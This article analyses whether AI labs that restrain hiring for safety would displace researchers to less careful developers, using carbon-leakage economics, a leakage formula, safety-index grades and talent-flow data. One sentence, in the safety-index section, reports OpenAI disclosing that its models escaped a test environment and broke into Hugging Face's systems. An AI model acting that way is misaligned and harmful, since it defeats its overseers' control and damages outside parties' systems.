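# Displacement of AI researchers to less careful developers when safety-minded labs restrain hiring

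## What hiring restraint is and why displacement is feared

A hiring restraint is a limit that an AI lab accepts on how many researchers it employs, what it pays them, whom it recruits, or what work it hires them to do. The labs in question train the most capable AI models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The limit would be meant to improve safety, because progress should slow if fewer people work on making models more powerful, leaving more time to make the models safe.

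The main objection to hiring restraint is that researchers whom a safety-minded lab declines to hire may join a less careful developer, which could leave the world no safer or even less safe. Displacement here means only moves caused by the restraint, so it excludes researchers who would have joined the less careful developer anyway.

### Four forms of restraint

A limit on headcount fixes the number of researchers at a lab, or how fast that number may grow. A limit on pay caps salaries, signing bonuses or share grants. The lab can still make as many offers as it likes, but candidates who have better ones will turn it down. A limit on recruiting from rivals lets the lab hire new graduates, academics and people from other industries, but not staff from competing labs. When two labs promise this to each other, they have a no-poach agreement. A lab can also limit hiring for particular roles.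 It might stop hiring people to improve its training methods but keep hiring people to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

These limits turn away different people with different alternatives, so displacement should vary with the form of limit. It should also vary with coverage, the share of frontier AI researchers whose employers are under the restraint. If only one lab limits hiring, every other lab can hire the people it turns away. Those people have fewer places to go if several labs act together. However, as Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), US antitrust law might treat a joint pause in development as an illegal agreement among competitors, and a joint limit on hiring would run a similar risk.

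### The case for restraint and the objection to it

The safety case for hiring restraint is that it would allow more time for safety work. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic argument that safety work takes time, and that a developer with too little of it at one stage may build something at the next stage that destroys humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that labs spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Hiring restraint would provide that time only if a lab with fewer researchers advances more slowly. This is plausible, since researchers are scarce and labs pay heavily for them, but it was a safer assumption a few years ago.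 By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab in that position may be able to replace some of the missing staff with computing power.

The displacement objection resembles a problem in climate policy that economists call carbon leakage. When one country taxes carbon, a cement or steel maker may shift production to a country without the tax, and part of the emissions saved at home reappear abroad. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but a researcher may do more harm at a developer with weaker safeguards, so hiring restraint could backfire even if only some of the researchers move. Whether it backfires depends on the leakage rate (the number of researchers less careful developers gain, divided by the number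 restrained labs give up) and on how much more dangerous a researcher's work becomes after the move.

Labs already apply this reasoning to pauses in development. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic warned that a slowdown could make the world more dangerous if it gave the most reckless developers time to close the technological gap. Anthropic was worried there about technology and market position and did not mention staff, but hiring is one way a rival catches up.

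Restrained hiring would have a second cost even if nobody moved to a less careful developer. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes recruiting as a way to spread good practice. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have spoken up. A lab that makes fewer offers would lose some of this influence. Amodei gives no figures, and he runs a company that has recruited thousands of candidates, so his account is a reason to look for the effect but little evidence of its size.

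### Belrose's argument and the reply

The claim that restraint would send researchers to places less careful about safety appeared in a 2023 debate over whether governments should pause AI development. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) assumed that a realistic pause would not be international, because the economic and military gains from staying out or cheating would tempt some countries to do so. She predicted that if one or more Western countries paused anyway, there would be a brain drain of the "least safety-conscious" researchers to labs based in countries without a pause. Many could work for these labs remotely, without leaving home. She also expected governments outside the pause to court AI investment and to care less about safety.

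This was a forecast. Belrose had no data on researchers' moves, and she expected at least some of the picture to prove wrong.

Her critics replied that she had misread the proposal. They meant a national pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international rules easier to reach, and those rules would leave far fewer places to flee to. Campaigners have held the same position since. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes the activist group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. It also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then everyone else does.

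Belrose was not persuaded. Calling a pause a stop-gap, she answered, does not mean that a global pause will follow, and the debate was partly about what happens if it doesn't. This seems right as far as it goes. The reply works only if the first step makes the later ones more likely, and if they come soon enough that the losses in between stay small. (Belrose also opposed a global pause, so success at the later steps would not have satisfied her either.)

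Belrose's argument concerns a nationwide legal ban on a kind of work. Displacement should be easier when a single lab restrains hiring, because the work stays legal and a researcher the lab turns away can apply to another company in the same city, often for similar work and pay. The people who leave under a national pause are the ones who most want to keep building and worry least about the risks, whereas a headcount limit displaces the people the lab would have hired next. At a lab known for safety, those people may be more cautious than the average researcher in the field. Some might decline to work for a less careful developer, and others might bring better habits with them.

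### What counts as "less careful"

Counting displacement to less careful developers requires a measure of how careful each developer is. The broadest recent measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition scores nine developers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
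|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | no |

(The institute prints OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

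The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published, and a survey filled some of the gaps. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good mark just by beating the others. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

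The index gives a usable ordering for studying displacement, with a visible gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. But which developers count as less careful depends on which labs restrain hiring. If only Anthropic does, all eight others qualify, and a researcher who goes to OpenAI adds to the leakage. If the top three restrain hiring together, only six qualify, and a move to OpenAI adds nothing to it. The ordering also changed between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

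The scores also need careful handling because the institute is a campaigning organisation. It wrote the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and Krueger, one of the seven graders, has given keynote speeches at protests for a pause. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the risk will also doubt its idea of good practice, although this advocacy does not make the grades wrong.

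The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' own reports are truthful. A developer that works carefully but publishes little would score badly. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

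The most serious problem is that the index rates developers' practices, not the danger that one more researcher would add. Anthropic's score is about eight times Mistral's, but this does not mean that a researcher is eight times as dangerous at Mistral. The danger depends on how capable the developer's models are, how much computing power it has and what the researcher works on there. A researcher may add less risk at a careless developer far behind the frontier than at a somewhat careless one close to it. The labs most likely to restrain hiring are more careful than the rest, but they are still far from safe, since the top grade is a C+.

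### Where matters stood in late 2026

Interest in slowing down grew quickly inside the labs during 2026. On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which later reached 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down now. Experts cited in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said the appeal went to the government because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

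The share of employees who signed varied by lab. A count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found 546 signatories among 5,567 employees at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 among 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 among 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9 percent). The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include all employees, including lawyers and salespeople, so the percentages are a poor measure of support among researchers. A substantial number of Meta employees also signed. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, which has the lowest score of any US company in the index, was conspicuously absent. If support for restraint follows the same pattern, the labs that limit their hiring will be the ones with better practices, and xAI will be free to recruit.

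The proposals that followed were about models, audits and computing power. OpenAI paused some model work in August over safety concerns (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September the heads of the largest US developers signed a White House accord. Its voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). xAI did sign this one, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

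In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and set out the drawbacks of using pretraining loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing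 power, but not the number of researchers.

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have announced that it would restrain hiring for the sake of safety, though labs have slowed hiring for other reasons. Meta froze the recruitment of AI researchers in August 2025 while it restructured its AI teams, according to Semafor's *Meta freezes hiring for AI teams* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" its hiring. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* ties the decision to financial pressure. Briefly's *Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to 'dramatically slow down' its pace* quotes Altman's own explanation, which was that AI would let the company do more with fewer people. These slowdowns can still help to show where researchers go, because a researcher who gets no offer has to find other work whatever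 the employer's motive.

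## How the leakage rate is calculated

The calculation for researchers borrows from climate economics, where leakage has a settled definition. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, write it as a fraction:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the coalition ÷ fall in emissions inside it

The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the coalition (the group of countries that tax or cap carbon) divided by the reduction inside it. Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the policy. If the coalition cuts 100 million tonnes and the rest of the world emits 20 million more as a result, the leakage rate is 20 percent and global emissions fall by 80 million tonnes. At 100 percent the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 100 percent it raises them, which is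 possible if foreign factories emit more carbon for each tonne of steel than the coalition's factories do.

The leakage rate for researchers uses the same formula, with people instead of tonnes of emissions. It counts only people, so the difference in danger between developers needs a separate calculation.

### Two ways for carbon to leak

The competitiveness channel includes factories that move and sales that foreign mills win from European ones when a carbon price makes European steel more expensive. The fuel channel works even if no factory moves. When the coalition burns less coal, oil and gas, the world price of these fuels falls and people elsewhere burn more of them.

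The size of each channel depends on elasticities, the percentage changes in the amount supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026) show in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* that the fuel channel is large when fuel supply responds weakly to price and fuel demand responds strongly. If producers keep pumping as the price falls, someone still burns the fuel. The competitiveness channel grows when fuel supply responds more strongly and fuel demand more weakly. In Böhringer and Rosendahl's simulations of European Union climate policy, the fuel channel dominated unless fuel supply was quite elastic and fuel demand quite inelastic.

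The fuel channel is also a better guide to hiring restraint than the usual comparison with moving factories. Developers buy research labour, much as factories buy coal. If restrained labs hire fewer researchers, wages should fall and other developers should hire more. This can happen without any lab relocating or any rival winning a customer.

### What models forecast

Branger and Quirion gathered 25 modelling studies from 2004 to 2012. Most used simulations of whole economies in which prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. Without a carbon tax on imports, the leakage estimates ranged from 2 to 41 percent and averaged 14 percent. Leakage was lower when the coalition was larger and higher when its target was more ambitious.

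A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers only systems in which a government caps total emissions and firms trade permits to emit. Across 25 modelling studies, the mean forecast leakage rate was 27 percent, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. This review too found lower leakage under larger policies, with each extra 10 percentage points of world emissions covered going with a rate about 4.7 points lower. The rate also depends on which countries join. In one model the review describes, leakage through the competitiveness channel fell from 28 percent to 3 percent once China joined the EU's efforts.

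The range is wide partly because studies use different methods. Chen and colleagues estimate that simulations of whole economies gave rates about 17 points lower than narrower models did, although earlier reviews had found the opposite. The labour formula below is a narrow model of a single market, so it may overstate leakage if Chen and colleagues are right about the direction of the difference.

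### What happened once carbon had a price

Studies of what firms did after the EU began its emissions trading system in 2005 mostly found less leakage than the models had forecast. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated the carbon emitted in making the goods that European countries import and export. They tested whether the system had shifted those flows, using four measures of its stringency, and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that operate in several countries, which should find it easiest to shift production. According to Chen and colleagues, that study also found no significant shift.

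Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies of investment and found that firms clearly shifted new investment away from regulated places (an average effect of 1.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.59). The same analysis for international trade gave an average effect of 0.03, with an interval that included zero. These numbers are effect sizes, so they cannot be compared directly with the models' leakage rates. But they suggest that firms leave existing plants where they are and build new ones elsewhere. Counting only job moves in the first year could therefore miss displacement of researchers, just as measuring only trade could miss carbon leakage.

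The gap between forecasts and measurements has several explanations. In the early phases of its carbon market, the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so they did not bear the full carbon price. But low costs cannot explain everything, because China's regional pilot systems averaged only about $5 a tonne and firms there still moved investment, and some emissions, to places without a carbon price. The methods also detect different things. Many models assume capital stays in place, so they leave out investment leakage. After-the-fact studies of firms cannot estimate leakage across a whole economy, because effects such as cheaper oil reach the regulated firms' foreign competitors and everyone else at the same time.

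Misch and Wingender (2021) point out in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* that a small change in trade does not show that leakage is small, because the leakage rate also depends on how much the policy cut emissions at home. If that cut was very small, even a slight shift in trade could offset a large fraction of it.

One study estimated both parts together using differences in energy prices, which vary much more than carbon prices, across 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. A one percent rise in a sector's energy price reduced its emissions by about 0.52 percent and the carbon in its exports by about 0.32 percent, with no clear effect on imports. Combining these responses with each country's trade gave an average leakage rate of 25 percent. The rate was 7 percent for the United States, whose carbon exports equal about 9 percent of the emissions in the calculation, and 38 percent for Austria,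 whose carbon exports equal more than half.

The rate was also lower here when countries acted together. Fifteen western European countries had a leakage rate of 15 percent when treated as one bloc, compared with 22 percent for Germany alone and 31 percent for France alone. A factory that moves from France to Germany counts as leakage for France but not for the bloc.

More recent estimates are similar or lower. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, studied manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. They found a median leakage rate of about 3 percent. The mean was higher, at 14 percent, because a few sectors in small open economies leaked heavily. An OECD study of cement and steel plants, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, puts leakage through trade at around 13 percent of the domestic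 reduction.

These figures offer little reassurance about hiring restraint, because they all measure leakage through trade. The effect of cheaper fuel is the channel most like a fall in researchers' pay, and Misch and Wingender say their method leaves it out.

Leakage inside one country may be a closer precedent, since a researcher can change labs without changing cities. Chen and colleagues cite one model that forecast 45 percent leakage from California's trading system, mainly because utilities can buy electricity from neighbouring states. Measurements of American electricity trade also suggest leakage, though the pooled effect was not statistically significant. In Japan, by contrast, firms under the Tokyo and Saitama systems also reduced emissions at sites the rules did not cover, perhaps because they could use what they learned about saving energy at all their sites.

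### Negative leakage

The Japanese result is a case of negative leakage, where a restriction in one place also reduces emissions in another. In *Negative Leakage* (2011), Don Fullerton, Daniel Karney and Kathy Baylis proposed a different mechanism for it. A carbon tax may lead power companies to use less coal and more capital and labour, for instance to build wind turbines. This draws capital and labour away from other industries, which then shrink and emit less.

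Negative leakage requires the taxed industry to change its methods more than it loses customers. If buyers switch to something else instead, the industry shrinks and releases capital and labour, leading to the usual positive leakage.

In *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, Carbone tested how large the effect might be by simulating the world as a single economy. He taxed carbon in electricity generation heavily enough to cut that sector's emissions by 20 percent. With his central assumptions, higher emissions in other sectors offset about 9.5 percent of the cut. Leakage rose to 17 percent if fuel producers supplied the same amount at any price, and fell to 2 percent if supply was perfectly elastic. Leakage was negative only in some of the runs with perfectly elastic supply, and the lowest figure was −8.5 percent.

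Something similar could happen with AI labs. A restrained lab might replace missing researchers with computing power and bid up the price of chips. Less careful developers could then afford fewer chips and would have less use for extra staff. But the more successfully the restrained lab replaces its researchers, the less it slows down, and the restraint was meant to slow it down. Carbone's result is also discouraging, because the negative effect outweighed the positive one only when supply was perfectly elastic, and the supply of experienced AI researchers is probably far from that.

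### The formula for researchers

Suppose that N researchers work in frontier AI. Restrained labs employ R of them and less careful developers employ U, so N = R + U. Everyone earns the same going rate. Two elasticities describe how people and developers respond when it changes:

- ε is the elasticity of supply to the field. If pay falls by one percent, the number of people willing to work in frontier AI falls by ε percent.
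- η is the elasticity of the less careful developers' demand, written as a positive number. If pay falls by one percent, they want to employ η percent more researchers.

Now let restrained labs give up X researchers. With fewer jobs on offer, pay falls by some fraction p. Because of the lower pay, εNp people leave the field or decide not to enter it, and less careful developers hire ηUp more. Pay stops falling when these two responses together account for everyone the restrained labs gave up:

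X = εNp + ηUp

It follows that p = X / (εN + ηU). Less careful developers gain ηUp researchers, and dividing their gain by X gives the leakage rate:

L = ηU / (εN + ηU)

L is the share of the response to lower pay that goes to less careful developers. The rest, 1 − L, is people doing something other than frontier AI.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N gives L = η(1 − c) / (ε + η(1 − c)), where c is coverage, the share of researchers at restrained labs. Leakage falls as coverage rises, but only if ε is above zero. If no researcher would leave the field at any pay, L is 100 percent at every level of coverage short of complete, because displaced researchers have nowhere else to go. A developer whose budget allows a fixed number of posts has an η of zero, so no displaced researchers move to it.

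This works like the fuel channel in carbon leakage, with researchers in place of coal. Leakage falls when the supply of researchers is more elastic and rises when demand for them is more elastic, which matches the directions Böhringer and Rosendahl found.

### Worked examples

The figures in this table are illustrative round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Neither elasticity is a measured value for AI researchers. In every row, the field has 10,000 researchers, η is 1, and the restrained labs give up 300 people.

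| Researchers at restrained labs (R) | Supply elasticity (ε) | Fall in pay | Gained by less careful developers | Lost to the field | Leakage rate (L) | Break-even hazard ratio (1/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.7% | 245 | 55 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 6,000 | 0.2 | 5% | 200 | 100 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 100 | 200 | 33% | 3 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 2.1% | 86 | 214 | 29% | 3.5 |

In the row with R at 6,000 and ε at 0.2, less careful developers employ 4,000 people, so ηU is 4,000. εN is 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000. The leakage rate is therefore 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 2,000), or 67 percent. Pay has to fall by 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5 percent. The less careful developers then employ 5 percent more people, which is 200, and the field shrinks by 1 percent, which is 100.

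Raising coverage to 90 percent halves the leakage rate. Fewer unrestrained employers are left to hire the 300 people, so pay falls further and more of them leave AI altogether. But each developer outside the agreement also gains more, with the less careful developers growing by 10 percent, compared with 5 percent at 60 percent coverage. If the worry is that one particular developer will catch up, a low leakage rate could be misleading, because that developer may be growing faster. The faster growth also gives every lab a stronger reason to stay out of the agreement or to leave it.

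A more elastic supply reduces leakage about as much as wider coverage does. With coverage still at 60 percent, raising ε from 0.2 to 1 reduces leakage to 29 percent. Only the ratio of the two elasticities matters, so doubling both ε and η leaves L unchanged. η is likely to be high where a developer can easily substitute between researchers and computing power or AI agents, and low where it has no spare chips for new staff to use.

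### The break-even hazard ratio

Restraint can still be worthwhile at a leakage rate of 67 percent, because a third of the researchers given up have left the field. Whether it is depends on how much more dangerous the others' work becomes. Let d be the danger that one more researcher adds at a restrained lab, and D the danger that one more adds at a less careful developer. Giving up X researchers removes Xd and adds LXD. The two cancel when LD = d, so

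break-even hazard ratio = D/d = 1/L

With 67 percent leakage, restraint backfires if a researcher is more than 1.5 times as dangerous at the less careful developer. With 33 percent the threshold is 3, and with 29 percent it is 3.5. A single lab with a tenth of the field backfires at only 1.2. (The less careful group is then everyone else, including labs nearly as careful as the restrained one, so the true ratio is probably lower in that case too.)

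The threshold equals 1 + εN/(ηU). This is always above 1, so in this model restraint is never harmful if research is equally dangerous everywhere. But if ε is close to zero, the threshold is barely above 1, and any real difference in safety practice is enough to make restraint harmful.

The calculation needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful.

The calculation treats people who leave the field as adding no danger, though some might go on to design AI chips or publish training methods from a university. If those who left still added a quarter as much danger as before, the threshold at 67 percent leakage would drop from 1.5 to about 1.4.

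The calculation assumes that each additional researcher adds a fixed amount of danger, which may not hold in a race between developers. Two hundred more researchers could make little difference if they join a developer that is far behind, but a great deal if they join one that is about to overtake the leader.

The calculation assumes that the researchers a lab gives up were making the world more dangerous while they worked there. This is reasonable for staff who make models more capable. But someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour probably reduces the danger, which makes d, the danger a researcher adds at that lab, negative and the ratio meaningless. A lab that gives up such people loses safety work whether or not anyone else hires them.

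The calculation assumes that restraint has no other effect on rivals. If recruiting spreads good practice, as Amodei believes, then a lab that recruits less leaves its rivals a little more dangerous, and the real threshold is lower than 1/L. The threshold would be higher if restraint encouraged other labs to restrain their hiring too.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on pay falling until everyone who still wants a research job has one, but pay may not fall. Employers are often slow to reduce it, particularly if they set it in long contracts and share grants. Leakage can then be lower or higher than the formula predicts. If less careful developers already have all the people they want at the going rate, they have no reason to hire more, and the researchers turned away must wait or leave the field. If these developers have been short of staff, each person turned away can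 fill an empty post. With 250 such posts open, they could take 250 of the 300 researchers, and leakage would be 83 percent with no change in pay.

Researchers can also start companies, but the formula assumes that U grows only because existing developers respond to cheaper labour. A new company brings its own investors and demand for staff, and can recruit from outside the field. Suppose that, in the 67 percent case, a few of the 200 people who moved had founded a startup and hired 120 physicists and programmers who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. If the startup was also less careful, less careful developers would have gained 320 researchers for the 300 that safety-minded labs gave up. That is a leakage rate of 107 percent, and the formula can never produce a rate above 100 percent. Carbon markets have a mild version of this problem, since trading systems that exempt small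 firms can push resources towards them, and some of those firms pollute more.

A restrained lab that falls behind may also lose customers, and the developers who gain them will have more money to spend on researchers at any level of pay. This is the labour version of the competitiveness channel. It would take longer to appear than the effect of cheaper labour and would add to that effect.

The formula has only two kinds of employer, but some labs may be as careful as the restrained ones without having accepted any restraint. Researchers who go to those labs stay in frontier AI but do not count as leakage. If half of the 4,000 unrestrained researchers in the 67 percent case worked at such labs, the rate would fall to 33 percent, because those labs would take half of the movers.

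Finally, researchers care where they work, but the formula assumes they have no preference between developers offering the same job at the same pay. Suppose half of the 300 people turned away would leave the field rather than work for a less careful developer. Only 150 would then look for work at one. Less careful developers would gain 100 of them, and leakage would again be 33 percent. The size of this correction depends on whom the labs turn away. Belrose's prediction that the least safety-conscious researchers would be the ones to go under a national pause implies a smaller correction, because few of those people would refuse to work for a less careful developer.

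### Where the carbon comparison fails

Unlike coal, researchers choose where they go, so restraint affects more than the researchers a lab turns away. It may also make the lab less attractive to people it wants to keep, who may resign if projects are short of staff or the most ambitious work is happening elsewhere. A carbon cap does not make a power station lose coal that its operator still wants to burn. However, a lab that makes a real sacrifice for safety may also find it easier to recruit people who care about safety, even at lower pay.

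The supply of researchers also adjusts more slowly than the supply of coal. A mining company can leave coal in the ground, but a trained researcher will probably keep working somewhere. Lower pay would discourage some students from entering the field, but that would reduce the number of researchers only years later. Experienced people can leave sooner, for finance or ordinary software work, so ε is not zero even in the first year, though it is probably smaller then than later. If ε were 0.05 in the short run, the case with 6,000 researchers at restrained labs would have a leakage rate of 89 percent and a break-even ratio of only 1.1.

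This counts against restraint, because its supporters mostly want to gain an extra year or two, and a supply response that takes five years would come too late to help. But less careful developers are also slow to respond in some ways, since they need budgets and computing power before they can use many more people. That delay would bring the early leakage rate back down.

The largest difference is that knowledge can be copied. A European mill loses a steel order that moves abroad, but a lab that loses a researcher keeps most of what the researcher worked out, because it still has the code, the records of experiments and the colleagues who took part. The new employer gains much of the same knowledge. A less careful developer can therefore gain more from a move than the restrained lab loses, and a leakage rate counted in people would understate the transfer. But knowledge also spreads through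 published papers and released models, and a developer that has already learned a method that way gains less from hiring its inventor.

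## Moves to rival firms and new startups

Data on where researchers go when they leave a lab are the best available guide to where they would go if a lab turned them away. The useful measure is the diversion share, the fraction of people leaving one employer who join another specific employer. No lab has restrained hiring for safety, so all the recorded moves took place while the main labs were recruiting heavily.

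### Where Google DeepMind's researchers went

The fullest recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, interns or customer-facing staff. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

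That leaves 40 percent unexplained. Some presumably joined smaller companies, founded their own or went to universities. Others may have been at home on full pay, because DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic and OpenAI have higher safety scores than DeepMind, and Meta has a lower one. So at least 21 percent of the leavers went to a less careful developer, and the figure could be as high as 61 percent if everyone in the unexplained group did too.

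Even the lower figure might rise if safety-minded labs restrained hiring. Anthropic and OpenAI together took 39 percent of the leavers. If both had been hiring less, or had promised not to recruit from DeepMind, some of those people would have needed somewhere else to go. Meta was the largest of the remaining destinations.

Zeki also compared how many people each company gained and lost.

| Developer | Arrivals for each departure | Period | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
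|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so the fall is large. But its latest figure is more recent than the others, and the ratio depends on both hiring and departures. If a lab stopped hiring, its ratio would fall sharply even if resignations did not rise. Anthropic and OpenAI also started from a much smaller base, which makes fast growth easier.

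The people who left DeepMind were more likely to know how to build frontier models than the people who joined. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text) made up 19.2 percent of those who left and 15.6 percent of those who joined. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki names Anthropic and Mistral as the main beneficiaries, and the two are at opposite ends of the safety index.

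### Why leavers differ from people a lab turns away

A researcher who leaves DeepMind has already worked at a leading lab and can usually choose among several offers. Someone whom a lab declines to hire may be younger, less well known, or already working for a competitor. The last group is important even when its members don't change jobs. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI applies to Anthropic, gets no offer because of a hiring restraint, and stays at OpenAI. OpenAI then has one more engineer than it would have had without the restraint. If Anthropic is the only restrained lab, this counts as leakage just as much as a new hire would.

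Where a lab's recruits come from is therefore as informative as where its leavers go. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire attributed the ratios partly to Anthropic being "the hot new startup" and to DeepMind having a larger, long-serving team that was ripe for movement, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figures predate Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025. But together with Zeki's more recent shares, they suggest that many of the people Anthropic turned away would stay at OpenAI or DeepMind, which are the two least worrying places for them.

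Leavers are also few compared with the people a restraint could affect. A lab with 1,000 researchers that grew at Anthropic's rate of 152 percent a year and gained 22 people for each one it lost would hire about 1,590 people in a year and lose about 70. If it limited its growth to 50 percent, it would hire about 1,020 fewer people. These figures are illustrative, since they combine a ratio for 2025 with what appears to be an average growth rate since 2022. Predicting what 1,020 people would do from the choices of 70 is risky, particularly because those 70 had already decided to leave.

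*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so most of the workers were far from frontier research. The top tenth of recruiting firms took 73 percent of AI hires in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. But the most central firms in the network changed often. In the United States, about 27 percent of them dropped out of the top tenth each year, compared with under 10 percent in the network of non-AI jobs. This suggests that displaced researchers would concentrate in a few companies, but not necessarily those that are most central when the restraint begins.

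The best-paid researchers are unlikely to move to universities in large numbers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. The 5 percent fall in industry pay in the earlier worked example, which assumed 60 percent coverage, would barely narrow this gap. The elasticity of supply to the field may therefore be quite low for top researchers, which would make leakage higher.

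### New companies

Researchers who cannot get the job they want can also start a company, and in 2026 investors put large sums into startups founded by AI researchers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and its valuation has reached $5.1 billion. In August, Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google and was its chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which builds AI for machine learning, science and engineering.

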